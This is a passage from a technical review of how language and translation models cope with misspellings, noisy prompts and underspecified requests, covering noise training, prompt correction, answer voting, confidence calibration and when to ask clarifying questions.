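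| Scrambled letters | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Wrong keys | 38.5 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Natural errors | 28.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Scrambled, wrong keys and natural | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Each model learned to handle the kind of error it was trained on and almost no others. Training on scrambled letters helped with swapped letters, since a swap is a mild scramble, but training on swaps didn't help with scrambles. In the table, no model trained only on synthetic errors did better on natural errors than the model trained on clean text. The model trained on natural errors did far better on them, but lost 14 points on clean text.

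Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the natural German errors to find out why. About a third spelled a word as it sounds ("Trozdem" for "Trotzdem") and another third left out letters, but their programs for generating synthetic errors produced neither kind.

Two years later, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*. Their program put one error in each of 40% of the words. The errors were divided equally among deleting a letter, inserting one, replacing one and swapping two, and the program made new ones on every pass through the data. They tested on misspellings from the same kinds of collection, at several rates. Each cell below gives the BLEU score after training on clean text, then the score after training with synthetic errors. The percentages are the share of words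 misspelt in the test.

| Translation from | Clean text | Few errors | More errors | Most errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 34.2 → 33.5 | 32.7 → 33.0 (2%) | 27.9 → 31.3 (10%) | 12.5 → 23.3 (39%) |
| French | 39.6 → 39.9 | 37.3 → 38.5 (3%) | 30.5 → 34.1 (13%) | 11.5 → 19.4 (54%) |
| Czech | 27.5 → 27.1 | 26.6 → 26.5 (2%) | 24.3 → 24.9 (6%) | 16.6 → 18.9 (25%) |

At the highest error rate, the training recovered half of the lost quality in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech, and it lowered scores on clean text by less than a point. When only 2% or 3% of words were misspelt, the training made little difference except in French.

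### Why the two results differ

Karpukhin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to deletions and insertions, which Belinkov and Bisk did not use. On the German test with the most errors, a model trained only on swaps scored 14.0 and one trained only on replacements scored 12.0, close to the 12.5 of a model trained on clean text, which agrees with the earlier results. Removing deletions from the full mixture lowered the score from 23.3 to 15.0, while removing swaps lowered it only to 23.1, so the total amount of noise can't explain the effect.

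In an earlier version of the paper, Karpukhin and colleagues suggest a reason. Their model recognised words by detecting letters at particular distances from one another. Deletions and insertions change those distances, so training on them would make the model more tolerant of shifted letters. If this is right, the value of deletions depends partly on that design, and a model that takes tokens as input may benefit from a different mixture of errors.

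The two experiments also differed in ways that nobody tested separately. Belinkov and Bisk damaged nearly every word that was long enough to alter, trained on one fixed altered copy of the data, and used an older type of network. Any of these could have made it harder for their models to generalize.

The overlap between synthetic and natural errors seems to matter too. Karpukhin and colleagues found that a single deletion, insertion, replacement or swap could produce 66% of the natural errors in German and 36% of those in French, and the recovery was larger in German. Czech doesn't fit this pattern, with 55% of errors covered but the smallest recovery. Most of the covered Czech errors are replacements, and a program that picks letters at random will seldom pick the wrong letter a learner would write.

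Much of Belinkov and Bisk's success with natural errors may have come from memorisation. They drew the errors for training and testing from the same lists, which held two or three misspellings per word on average, so the model had often seen a test misspelling paired with its correct translation. Karpukhin and colleagues split their list so that no misspelling appeared in both training and testing. They report that training on natural errors then worked only about as well as training on clean text, but they give no scores. They suspect that the list had too little variety for the model to learn anything general from it.

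This weakens the conclusion that only training on natural errors prepares a model for natural errors. Lists of real misspellings are still useful, because many people make the same mistakes and the common ones a model has memorised will appear again in its inputs.

In Ebrahimi and colleagues' translation experiments, training on random letter edits helped much more with keyboard typos than with natural errors, so their results fall between the two.

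Training on spelling errors also seems to help little with other features of informal writing, and better spelling noise probably won't change that. When Karpukhin and colleagues tested their method on Reddit posts, the translation score rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French into English and fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English into French. The posts contained few misspellings and were difficult because of new words, emoticons, loose grammar and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique". Random single-letter edits don't resemble these features.

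### Output shift in language models

Modern language models are first trained on far more text than those translation programs were. Tao and colleagues measured transfer in such models by how much an alteration to the input changes the output. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The researchers compared these probabilities for a clean sentence and its altered copy using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which some consistency training also uses. The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities match and 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, when they don't overlap at all.

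Suppose a model has only two possible next words and gives "flight" a probability of 90% on the clean text. A divergence of 0.30 would mean the probability fell to about 17% on the altered text. A divergence of 0.17 would mean it fell to about 36%, so the output would still have changed a lot.

Tao and colleagues further trained the upper layers of several models on text with either random wrong characters or missing words. The table shows the average shift when 10% of characters or words were altered.

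| Further training | Wrong characters | Missing words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| On wrong characters | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| On missing words | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Training on missing words reduced the shift from wrong characters as much as training on wrong characters did. This could be strong transfer, or the cause may be something the two treatments share, such as the extra training itself. The table doesn't include models trained further on clean text, so it can't rule out the second explanation. The shift from missing words barely changed, perhaps because it was small to begin with.

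A smaller shift doesn't guarantee better answers. In their experiment with noisy instructions, Tao and colleagues tested two Qwen models on sorting news articles and judging film reviews. With 10% of characters wrong, accuracy rose by 2 and 5 points in two of the four combinations of model and task, and fell by 2 and 3 points in the others. Accuracy rose consistently, by 5 to 19 points, only when 30% of characters were wrong, which leaves about one five-letter word in six intact. Accuracy on error-free input fell by 3 and 4 points in two of the four combinations, though the researchers describe it as essentially unchanged.

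The result was different for sentence-embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one list of numbers so that a search engine can find texts with similar meanings. Tao and colleagues trained two versions of BERT to do this. For one version, they replaced half of the training pairs with clean sentences paired with their misspelt copies. With 10% of characters wrong, that version kept 59% of its performance, compared with 52% for the other. It did no better when words were missing. Training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard errors worked just as well against wrong characters and preserved the model's robustness to missing words.

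Similar models already keep almost 90% of their performance when a tenth of the words are missing, so the training had less room to help with missing words. This makes the result only moderate evidence that gains are limited to the kind of noise used in training.

### Code models tuned on altered instructions

Much of the improvement after noise training can come from the tuning itself, as Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) show in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*. They tuned small code-writing models on 30,087 programming instructions and altered the wording in nine ways. Three changed letters (typos, swaps or capitals), three changed words (synonyms or different endings), and three rewrote whole sentences (a change of tense, or translation into another language and back).

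The researchers tested the models on 161 short Python problems from HumanEval. The table gives the average percentage solved by six models, counting one twice because the researchers ran it at two numerical precisions.

| | Clean problems | Altered problems |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 26.1 | 6.2 |
| Tuned on clean instructions | 30.9 | 26.3 |
| Tuned on altered instructions | 29.9 | 26.8 |

Tuning on altered instructions raised the score on altered problems by 20.6 points, and tuning on clean ones raised it by 20.1, a difference of less than one problem in 161. Liu and colleagues emphasise the relative drop in score from clean to altered problems, which was 12.8% after tuning on clean instructions and 8.2% after tuning on altered ones. That looks like a larger improvement partly because the model tuned on altered instructions scored lower on clean problems.

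For the smallest model, StarCoderBase-1B, they also compared different kinds of alteration.

| Tuned on | Clean | Letter changes | Word changes | Sentence rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean instructions | 21.3 | 14.3 | 18.4 | 18.9 |
| Letter changes | 17.9 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Word changes | 17.1 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 16.8 |
| Sentence rewrites | 20.7 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 20.0 |
| All of them mixed | 20.2 | 16.6 | 18.5 | 19.2 |

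Training on letter changes helped a little with letter changes and lowered the score on everything else. Training on word changes lowered the score even on word changes. The mixture was the only version that did at least as well as clean tuning on all three kinds of altered problem, though its lead on word changes was only 0.1 points. Among the letter changes, clean tuning scored higher on typos and swaps than tuning on typos, swaps or capitals did. On problems with altered capitals, all three kinds of noise helped, by 1.2 to 1.5 points.

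Each of these differences is only a few problems, so the ranking of the kinds of noise isn't reliable. The models also failed about 70% of the clean problems, and a typo can't do harm on a problem that the model would fail anyway. A stronger model has more correct answers that typos could turn wrong, and it may respond differently to the same training.

### Between random noise and adversarial examples

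Training on random noise might also give some protection against errors chosen by a search, but the evidence from text is mixed. In the *HotFlip* experiments, training on random letter changes gave almost no protection against a search, but Steger and colleagues found that training on random splits of words into tokens did help against adversarial changes.

Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) ran a direct test with speech recognisers in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*. They trained four types of recogniser on 100 hours of audiobooks. One version of each was trained on clean recordings, and another on recordings with changes of speed, background noise and echo. They then searched for a faint sound that, when added to a recording, would make the recogniser output a sentence they had chosen. The search ran for up to 3,000 steps on each of 300 recordings.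 The table shows how often it succeeded and how often the recognisers transcribed ordinary noisy speech without a mistake.

| Recogniser | Search succeeded, clean training | Search succeeded, noise training | Noisy speech correct, clean training | Noisy speech correct, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec | 100% | 100% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| seq2seq 1 | 88.3% | 74.0% | 54.3% | 65.3% |
| seq2seq 2 | 98.3% | 96.0% | not clear | 56.7% |
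| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 52.3% | 53.7% |

Pizzi and colleagues conclude that noise training improves robustness to both ordinary noise and adversarial attacks. The protection against attacks was clear in only one of the four speech recognisers, and even there attacks succeeded three times in four. Noise training did make both seq2seq models harder to attack, since the added sound needed a peak about 1.5 to 1.6 times as high. These two models also improved most on ordinary noise, measured by the share of words they got wrong. This fits Ford and colleagues' argument that the two kinds of robustness are linked, but four models are too few to establish it. Sound, unlike letters, can change by tiny amounts, so the result is more relevant to small shifts in embeddings than to typos.

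Adversarial training can also help with ordinary noise. In *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018) trained speech recognisers on extra recordings altered to raise the model's loss. The recognisers then made fewer errors on speech with background noise or recorded with different microphones. The largest improvement, a 23% relative reduction in word errors, also depended on training one model to imitate another.

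For text, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2021) compared random and adversarial training on real errors in *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation*. They had a Chinese version of BERT look for metaphor, personification and parallelism in sentences from primary school essays. More than 20 people copied out the test sentences by hand, and two commercial programs read photographs of the pages, making mistakes in 3% and 6% of the text. Averaged over the three tasks and two programs, the F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100 were:

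| Training | Clean sentences | Sentences with scanning errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 81.3 | 76.8 |
| Random insertions, deletions and replacements added | 82.3 | 78.5 |
| Word replacements found by a search added | 82.5 | 78.8 |
| Imitated scanning errors added | 82.4 | 79.4 |
| Imitated errors, with emphasis on the hardest | 83.7 | 81.5 |

On these errors, training on searched replacements helped about as much as training on random edits. Scores on clean sentences rose by about a point in both cases, which suggests that much of the gain came from the model learning the task better. Training on errors that imitated those made by the scanning programs did slightly better than either. The largest gain came from the last method, which kept only the altered sentences that changed the model's internal representation most and penalised differences between its answers to clean and altered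 versions.

That method resembles adversarial training because the choice of examples depends on the current model, but it selects from realistic errors instead of searching for any edit that hurts performance. All these comparisons are uncertain because only 48 of the roughly 2,000 test sentences contained parallelism. Finding one more or one fewer changes the share found by about 2 percentage points.

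### Questions written to fool a model

Some examples confuse a model even though their text contains no errors. A question can be hard because it requires arithmetic, or because it shares no words with the passage that answers it. Such questions test whether difficult training examples are useful in general.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised experiment on this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They paid people to read short Wikipedia passages and write five questions about each. They randomly assigned some writers to work without a model and others to see a model's answers as they wrote, with a bonus for each question it got wrong. Because the assignment was random, differences between the two groups' questions are due to the task and not to the writers.

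The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of each kind of question. The next table gives the average percentage of RoBERTa's answers that exactly matched the reference when the question writers had tried to fool BERT. It covers three test sets that other people had written to fool models and 12 sets from other sources.

| Training questions | Three adversarial test sets | Twelve other test sets |
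|---|---|---|
| Written without a model | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| Written to fool BERT, whether or not they did | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| Written to fool BERT, only those that did | 32.8 | 38.0 |

Kaushik and colleagues found that training on questions written to fool a model raised scores on other such questions by about 9 points but slightly lowered scores on other question sets. Training only on the questions that did fool the model lowered scores on those other sets by 6 points and didn't help on the adversarial sets. BERT lost more than RoBERTa, averaging 23.4% on the 12 other sets after training on the questions that fooled the model and 33.2% after training on ordinary ones. When they added the new questions to 23,100 existing ones, the effects were similar but smaller.

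A likely reason is that the writers learned which questions the model was bad at and wrote more of them, which made the training set less like the questions people normally ask. Of the questions held back for checking, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. Questions that needed reasoning about numbers were more common among those written to fool it. RoBERTa did improve on one of the 12 sets, DROP, from 24.4% to 34.1% or more, but DROP also contains questions that people wrote to defeat a model.

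Later work suggests that the result depends on how long the process continues. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) tested whether many rounds of writing adversarial examples, with the model updated along the way, would cover more kinds of weakness than one round. On 1,000 examples that experts wrote to be challenging, without trying to fool a particular model, models trained on the adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors than models trained on ordinary ones. But all the examples concerned the same ten passages, so the gain doesn't show how the method would do on new subjects, where Kaushik and colleagues saw the losses.

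Another approach is to choose difficult examples from an ordinary dataset instead of asking people to write them. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) recorded the probability that a model gave to the right answer on each pass through the training data, and called an example ambiguous if this probability varied a lot. Models trained on only the most ambiguous third of the data were generally at least as accurate on test sets from other sources as models trained on all of it. As with searched text, the examples with the highest loss, which the model kept getting wrong, were less useful, and many of them had incorrect labels.

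### Results side by side

The table lists the main comparisons in which models were trained on one kind of input and tested on another. The third column gives the score without the training, then with it. For the code model, "without" means it was tuned on clean instructions. Higher scores are better except where marked.

| Trained on | Tested on | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | Natural misspellings, French | 17.4 → 16.9 BLEU | Belinkov and Bisk |
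| Natural misspellings | Wrong keys, French | 8.3 → 6.6 BLEU | Belinkov and Bisk |
| Four synthetic errors | Natural misspellings in 39% of words, German | 12.5 → 23.3 BLEU | Karpukhin and colleagues |
| Four synthetic errors | Reddit posts, French | 23.6 → 24.1 BLEU | Karpukhin and colleagues |
| Missing words | Wrong characters | 0.30 → 0.17 output shift (lower is better) | Tao and colleagues |
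| Wrong characters | Missing words | 0.17 → 0.15 output shift (lower is better) | Tao and colleagues |
| Letter changes | Word changes, small code model | 18.4% → 15.2% solved | Liu and colleagues |
| Sentence rewrites | Letter changes, small code model | 14.3% → 15.2% solved | Liu and colleagues |
| Random edits | Real scanning errors | 76.8 → 78.5 F1 | Xu, Ding and colleagues |
| Searched word replacements | Real scanning errors | 76.8 → 78.8 F1 | Xu, Ding and colleagues |
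| Background noise, echo and speed changes | Searched sounds, average of four recognisers | 96.7% → 92.5% fooled (lower is better) | Pizzi and colleagues |
| Questions that fooled BERT | Twelve other question sets, RoBERTa | 43.9% → 38.0% correct | Kaushik and colleagues |

Training on a mixture of errors produced the largest gain in accuracy or translation quality, measured on text with far more misspellings than most people produce. None of these experiments measured whether training on typos helps a current assistant handle natural misspellings. A developer can test this by leaving one kind of error out of the training mixture and testing the model on that kind.

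## Correcting the text instead of training the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and correct each prompt before the model reads it. Training is worthwhile only if it works better than this. In *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for training because a separate correction step adds time and expense to every request, and its mistakes can distort what the user meant. Their method trains a model to respond to a noisy prompt as it would to the clean one. But the gain they emphasise, an average of 3.64% in accuracy, is over another training method, so it doesn't show whether training works better than correcting the prompt.

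### Ways to repair a prompt

Suppose someone types "book a fligt form San Jose to NYC on Friday". A spellchecker looks up each word in a dictionary. It doesn't find "fligt", so it lists the dictionary words one or two letter changes away and picks one, often the most common. Here it picks "flight". It doesn't change "form" to "from", because "form" is also in the dictionary.

A language model can use the rest of the sentence to correct a word, so it can also fix "form" typed for "from". The developer first asks a model to correct the prompt, then gives the result to the model that does the task, which may be the same one. The developer can also repeat the correction until the text stops changing or the number of repeats reaches a limit. *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (2024) tried correcting instructions first and found that the open models of the time had limited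 ability to do so.

Another option is to fine-tune a separate model to correct text, using pairs of damaged and clean sentences. This still involves training, but the main model doesn't change, and one corrector can serve several models.

In voting, a program makes several versions of the prompt, the model answers each one, and the program picks the most common answer. This doesn't depend on finding the right text. With two possible answers and five independent votes, the majority would be right 84% of the time if each vote were right 70% of the time, but only 32% of the time if each vote were right 40% of the time. Real votes aren't independent, because all the versions come from the same prompt and may share its error.

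### Self-correction against its rivals

*Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these repairs on Llama 3 8B and a smaller model, Flan-T5 Large. The models had to judge whether sentences were grammatical, whether a passage answered a question, and whether film reviews were positive. The researchers altered only the instruction before each item, such as "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text". They searched for the changes that lowered accuracy most, either altering letters ("Evaluane", "clahsify") or replacing words ("Estimating the emotion"), but kept answer labels such as "positive" unchanged.

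The table gives the relative drop in accuracy, in per cent, and how much of the average drop each method removed.

| | Letters changed | Words replaced | Share of drop removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 7.7 | 17.4 | |
| Smoothing | 11.0 | 18.2 | −16% |
| Vote over five rewrites | 3.7 | 13.0 | 33% |
| Aligned representations | 5.3 | 11.3 | 34% |
| Self-correction, once | 1.6 | 13.0 | 42% |
| Self-correction, up to five times | 1.5 | 12.5 | 44% |
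| Tuned corrector, up to five times | 3.0 | 7.2 | 59% |

Smoothing replaces important words with ones that make the sentence more predictable to GPT-2. It made results worse, probably because the more predictable wording can differ from the original. Alignment, a form of consistency training, fine-tunes the model so that its internal state halfway through the layers is similar for the altered and the clean instruction.

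Self-correction was made easier by instructions of one or two conventionally worded sentences, and by a correction prompt that listed the labels to keep and gave three worked examples of similar instructions. Repeating the correction added little, and on the task about passages and questions it increased the drop from 8.5% to 9.1%. Tuning the corrector helped more, but only on replaced words. On changed letters, the tuned corrector did worse than the untuned model. Agrawal and colleagues give no result for the tuned corrector without repetition, so the effect of repeating it is unknown. None of the methods lowered accuracy on clean instructions, which averaged 80.1%, by more than about a point.

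The tuned corrector and the aligned model learned from the same 2,882 pairs of sentences, and the drop was smaller with the corrector for both kinds of change. This favours training a corrector over training the model, but alignment is only one way to train the model, and unlike noise training, it didn't use correct answers. Correcting a fixed instruction also takes unusually little work, because a developer can do it once and use the result for thousands of items, whereas an assistant's users send a new prompt each time.

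### Voting over altered copies

In the test by Agrawal and colleagues, a vote over five rewrites did worse than a single correction on text with changed letters. The vote used rewrites sampled at random, while the single correction used the model's most likely rewrite, which may explain the difference.

*Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) tests voting on questions that were clean to begin with. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 400 questions from each of six benchmarks. Compared with a single answer, voting raised accuracy by 1.8 points with paraphrased copies of the question, 1.2 points with misspelt copies and 0.9 points with repeats of the same question. Answers disagreed on 37.8% of questions with misspelt copies and 27.4% with paraphrases, yet the misspelt copies improved accuracy less. A paraphrase may help the model read the question better, whereas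 a typo often just causes a wrong answer.

The benefit shrank in stronger models. On a general-knowledge test in 14 languages, voting over misspelt copies raised Haiku's accuracy from 79.75% to 81.25% but lowered the larger Claude 4.5 Opus's from 88.25% to 87.00%, a drop of five questions out of 400. Voting also costs roughly two to six times as much as answering once, and it works only when a program can tell whether two answers are the same. It can turn a consistent mistake into a confident result. Since Kozodoi and colleagues did not start from misspelt questions, their gains don't show how much accuracy voting would recover when a user makes a typo.

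### Restoring French text

French is a favourable test for a spellchecker, because people often leave out apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai") and accents ("ecole" for "école"), and both are usually easy to restore. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from these two changes and from wrong keys on a French keyboard. It has 4,200 questions covering seven kinds of task, each with a lightly and a heavily altered version. The heavier version altered about 5% of words for apostrophes and 10% for accents and wrong keys. The researchers left numbers unchanged and excluded words that an edit would turn into another common word, such as "d'eux" (of them), which becomes "deux" (two).

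They repaired the text with LanguageTool, an open-source checker, but accepted a suggestion only if it restored an apostrophe or accents, or replaced one letter with one next to it on the keyboard. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the 3,360 more heavily altered test questions, and how many answers the repair changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

| | Clean | Altered | Repaired | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
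|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0 | 72.2 | 73.1 | 83 | 52 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.4 | 77.1 | 77.9 | 73 | 47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.7 | 80.0 | 80.3 | 64 | 53 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.4 | 61.1 | 61.7 | 146 | 125 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.9 | 74.7 | 74.9 | 87 | 80 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 64 | 56 |

Repairing the text recovered between 18% and 59% of the lost accuracy, but only the two smaller Qwen models gained clearly more than chance would produce. The repair spoiled about four correct answers for every five wrong ones it fixed. A more likely cause than bad corrections is that the model's top answers to these questions were nearly tied, so any change to the text could change its answer. Bad corrections probably account for only a minority of the spoiled answers, since the same procedure spoiled at most ten answers per model on clean text.

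### Recalibrating confidence

Yu and colleagues also tried to repair the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it gets 80% of answers right when it is 80% confident. They used temperature scaling, which divides the model's score for each answer by a number *T* before turning the scores into probabilities:

$$p_T(y)=\frac{\exp(s_y/T)}{\sum_k\exp(s_k/T)}$$

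Here *s* is the average log-probability the model gives to an answer's tokens. A *T* above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. The best *T* for Gemma-3-27B was 2.38, which would turn probabilities of 95% and 5% into 78% and 22%. The order of the answers stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

The researchers chose *T* for each model on 840 separate clean questions, then applied it to altered ones. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten bands of confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bands with more answers. On the heavily altered questions, the gap fell from 4.6–24.2 points, depending on the model, to 1.5–6.1. Repairing the text and then rescaling gave the lowest average loss for every model at both levels of alteration. For Gemma-3-27B at the heavier level, the loss was 0.897 without repair or rescaling, 0.879 with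 repair alone, 0.605 with rescaling alone and 0.592 with both.

Most of this improvement has little to do with typos. Gemma-3-27B was already overconfident on clean text, with a gap of 16.4 points, and the alterations raised this only to 16.6. The improvement doesn't contradict Brom and Weigang's finding that confidence thresholds set on clean text let through too many errors on noisy text, because calibration can be good on average but poor at a particular level of confidence. When Qwen3-14B was 40% to 50% confident, it was right 50.9% of the time on clean questions and 33.6% of the time on heavily altered ones, so no single *T* can correct both.

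### When a correction changes the request

Suppose a user types "book a flight from Accra to Lome on Fridya". "Lome" is Lomé, the capital of Togo, without its accent. The only real error is "Fridya", which the booking assistant might have understood without correction.

If a user asks for a flight from Accra to "Lome", a simple spellchecker without Lomé in its dictionary might change the word to "some". That leaves an odd sentence, which the assistant could ask the user about. A language model might instead return "book a flight from Accra to Rome on Friday", which looks correct, so the assistant books a flight to Italy. A second round of correction is unlikely to change "Rome" because nothing in the sentence looks wrong. A vote among several rewrites will also choose "Rome" if most of them contain it.

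A corrector can damage other correct text in the same way. If it changes an oddly spelt variable name in a question about code, the name no longer matches the rest of the program. In African American English, "She been married" can mean that she has been married for a long time and still is, but correcting it to "She has been married" may suggest that the marriage is over. A corrector can also replace a correct but unusual number with a more familiar one, or fill a gap with a word the user didn't intend.

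These mistakes matter because a repair step processes every prompt, including those that need no repair. Suppose typos would make a model fail on 5% of prompts, and a corrector prevents half of those failures. Accuracy rises by 2.5 percentage points, but that gain disappears if the corrector makes the model fail on about 2.6% of the other prompts.

Developers can limit the damage by restricting what a corrector may change. *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (2026) used a prompt instructing a model to change as little as possible and to keep correctly spelt names and foreign words. Yang, Nguyen and colleagues limit how much a rewrite may change the prompt's length, to catch deleted conditions and invented requirements, but this stops only large changes in length. Deleting "on Friday" from the flight request shortens it by less than a quarter, which is within their limit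 of a half, and replacing "Lome" with "Rome" doesn't change its length.

Repairing the text also delays the answer. A spellchecker takes little time, but five rounds of self-correction require up to five runs of a language model before the task begins. The runs in a vote can happen at the same time, which shortens the delay but doesn't reduce the cost.

### Why the results disagree

Agrawal and colleagues found that self-correction removed most of the harm caused by changed letters, and Yu and colleagues undid part of the harm in their own tests with a spellchecker. But in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, neither method consistently restored accuracy.

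Sample size partly explains the conflicting results on spellchecking. The French repair raised accuracy by about half a percentage point on average. Zhu and colleagues used 100 questions per condition, so the same gain in their test would be half a question. But their typos had lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points, so a spellchecker that recovered half the loss should have produced five to eight more correct answers. The actual changes ranged from three more to four fewer.

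Error rate doesn't explain the difference well, since both experiments damaged about a tenth of the words, not counting the French apostrophes. The French checker had an advantage because it accepted only edits that reversed the kinds of error the researchers had introduced. An ordinary checker can change a word with swapped letters into a real but wrong word. The French benchmark also left numbers intact, whereas some of the mathematics problems that Zhu and colleagues altered were missing a number needed to solve them.

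The difference in self-correction is larger. Model ability is unlikely to be the main reason, because Llama 3 8B and Llama-3.1-8B are closely related, but the texts they corrected were very different. Agrawal and colleagues had the model correct one stock instruction with the labels protected, and a model can often classify a review correctly even if the instruction is slightly off. Zhu and colleagues had the model rewrite whole problems and passages, where changing one detail can change the answer. Rewriting with a 70-billion-parameter model avoided the collapse on passages but did not improve results on mathematics. A stronger model may therefore do less damage without recovering much more.

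Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should build robustness into the model, because later repair cannot bring back what the typo removed. When they restored the original tokens, accuracy recovered fully, which was inevitable because this recreated the clean prompt. An accurate enough corrector would therefore be enough wherever the original word can still be recovered. When the word can't be recovered, as with many changed numbers, training on typos can't recover it either, because the trained model receives the same text.

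## Incomplete prompts: training a model to notice what is missing and ask

Noise training pairs each altered prompt with the original answer. So if a program deletes "on Friday" from a flight request, the model learns to guess the day.

Suppose 30% of the original requests were for a Friday, the most common day. If the day is deleted from the text, the model minimizes its training loss by giving Friday a probability of 30%. An assistant that picks the most likely day will then book Friday for everyone and be wrong 70% of the time. Training would also penalize the model for asking "Which day?", because the stored answer is a booking. The random word deletions that Alajrami and colleagues used carry the same risk.

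A developer can avoid this by using a clarifying question as the correct answer in the training data, but a model trained only on incomplete prompts could learn to ask about everything. Cao, Wen and Wang (2026), in *Clarify or Answer*, guard against this with matched sets of questions about photographs. One question is whether a photo was taken in the first or second half of the year, which depends on where the photographer was. Adding the location makes the question answerable, while adding an irrelevant fact only makes it longer. A model trained on such sets can't use length to decide whether to ask, so it has to check whether the needed fact is there.

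### Kinds of missing information

Some gaps don't need a question. Suppose a user asks a booking assistant for "a flight from San Jose to NYC".

| Missing detail | What the assistant has to go on | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Which San Jose | The user's profile gives an address in California | Use the California airport |
| Number of passengers | Most people who don't give a number want one ticket | Assume one, and say so before booking |
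| Day of travel | Nothing | Ask |

The same detail can belong in different rows, depending on what information the assistant has. If the user's calendar shows a meeting in New York on Saturday morning, the assistant can propose Friday and ask only for confirmation.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined what three junior researchers left out of their questions to a deep research agent, a program that searches the web and writes a long report with citations. The study compared 203 initial questions with the versions the researchers settled on after seeing an answer. In 176 cases the final version contained new information. The initial question had lacked a limit such as a period or place in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. Three people are a small sample, and the method finds only gaps that the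 person eventually noticed.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) examined 112 bug reports and feature requests that experts had marked as badly underspecified. They found six kinds of missing information: the error, the expected behaviour, details of the fix, outside references, steps to reproduce the problem, and software versions. Their paper is inconsistent about whether 65% of the reports lacked the error or the expected behaviour. Removing information from fuller reports lowered the share that a coding agent solved from 43.8% to 23.7%. Missing error information seemed to matter most, but the uncertainty ranges for the six kinds overlap.

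### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a request has two possible readings, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1 for the user's time and annoyance. Answering the likelier reading at once scores 0.7 on average. Asking first scores 0.9 if the reply settles which reading is right, so the model should ask. With these values, the model should answer at once only when the likelier reading has a probability above 90%.

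Before subtracting its cost, the question is worth 0.3, the difference between 1 and 0.7. This is the value of information, which M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write for a question *a* after a conversation *h* as

$$V(a\mid h)=\mathbb{E}_{o\mid h,a}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}\big[U(y)\mid h,a,o\big]\Big]-\max_y \mathbb{E}\big[U(y)\mid h\big]$$

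Here *o* is the user's reply, *y* is what the assistant produces, and *U* is how much *y* is worth to the user. The first term is the highest *U* the assistant can expect once it has the reply, and the second is the highest it can expect now.

Mistakes can cost more than a missed benefit, and users don't always reply. Let *p* be the probability of the likelier reading, *L* the loss from a wrong answer, *c* the cost of a question and *r* the chance that the question brings a useful reply. If no useful reply comes, the model goes with its best guess. Asking is then better when

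$$r\,(1-p)\,(1+L)>c$$

| Situation | *r* | *L* | *c* | Ask if confidence is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 90% |
| A wrong answer does serious harm | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 99% |
| The user dislikes interruptions | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Only half the questions bring a useful reply | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 80% |
| The user can't reply | 0 | any | 0.1 | never |

If the user can't reply and *L* is 9, acting on the 70% reading has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2.0. Doing nothing has a value of 0, so the assistant should hold off unless it is at least 90% sure. It can also look for a step that is easy to undo, such as preparing the booking without paying. When someone only wants information, it can often cover both readings in one answer.

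The calculation assumes that readings the model rates at 70% are correct 70% of the time. A model that fails to detect the second reading will put its confidence in the first near 100% and never ask, whatever the threshold.

### What current models do

Current agents often fail to notice that a question is missing details. Wen and colleagues removed details from questions in three research benchmarks and gave them to GPT-5.4 and two open research agents. All three most often answered with no sign that they had recognised anything was missing. When they did recognise it, they usually stated an assumption and continued.

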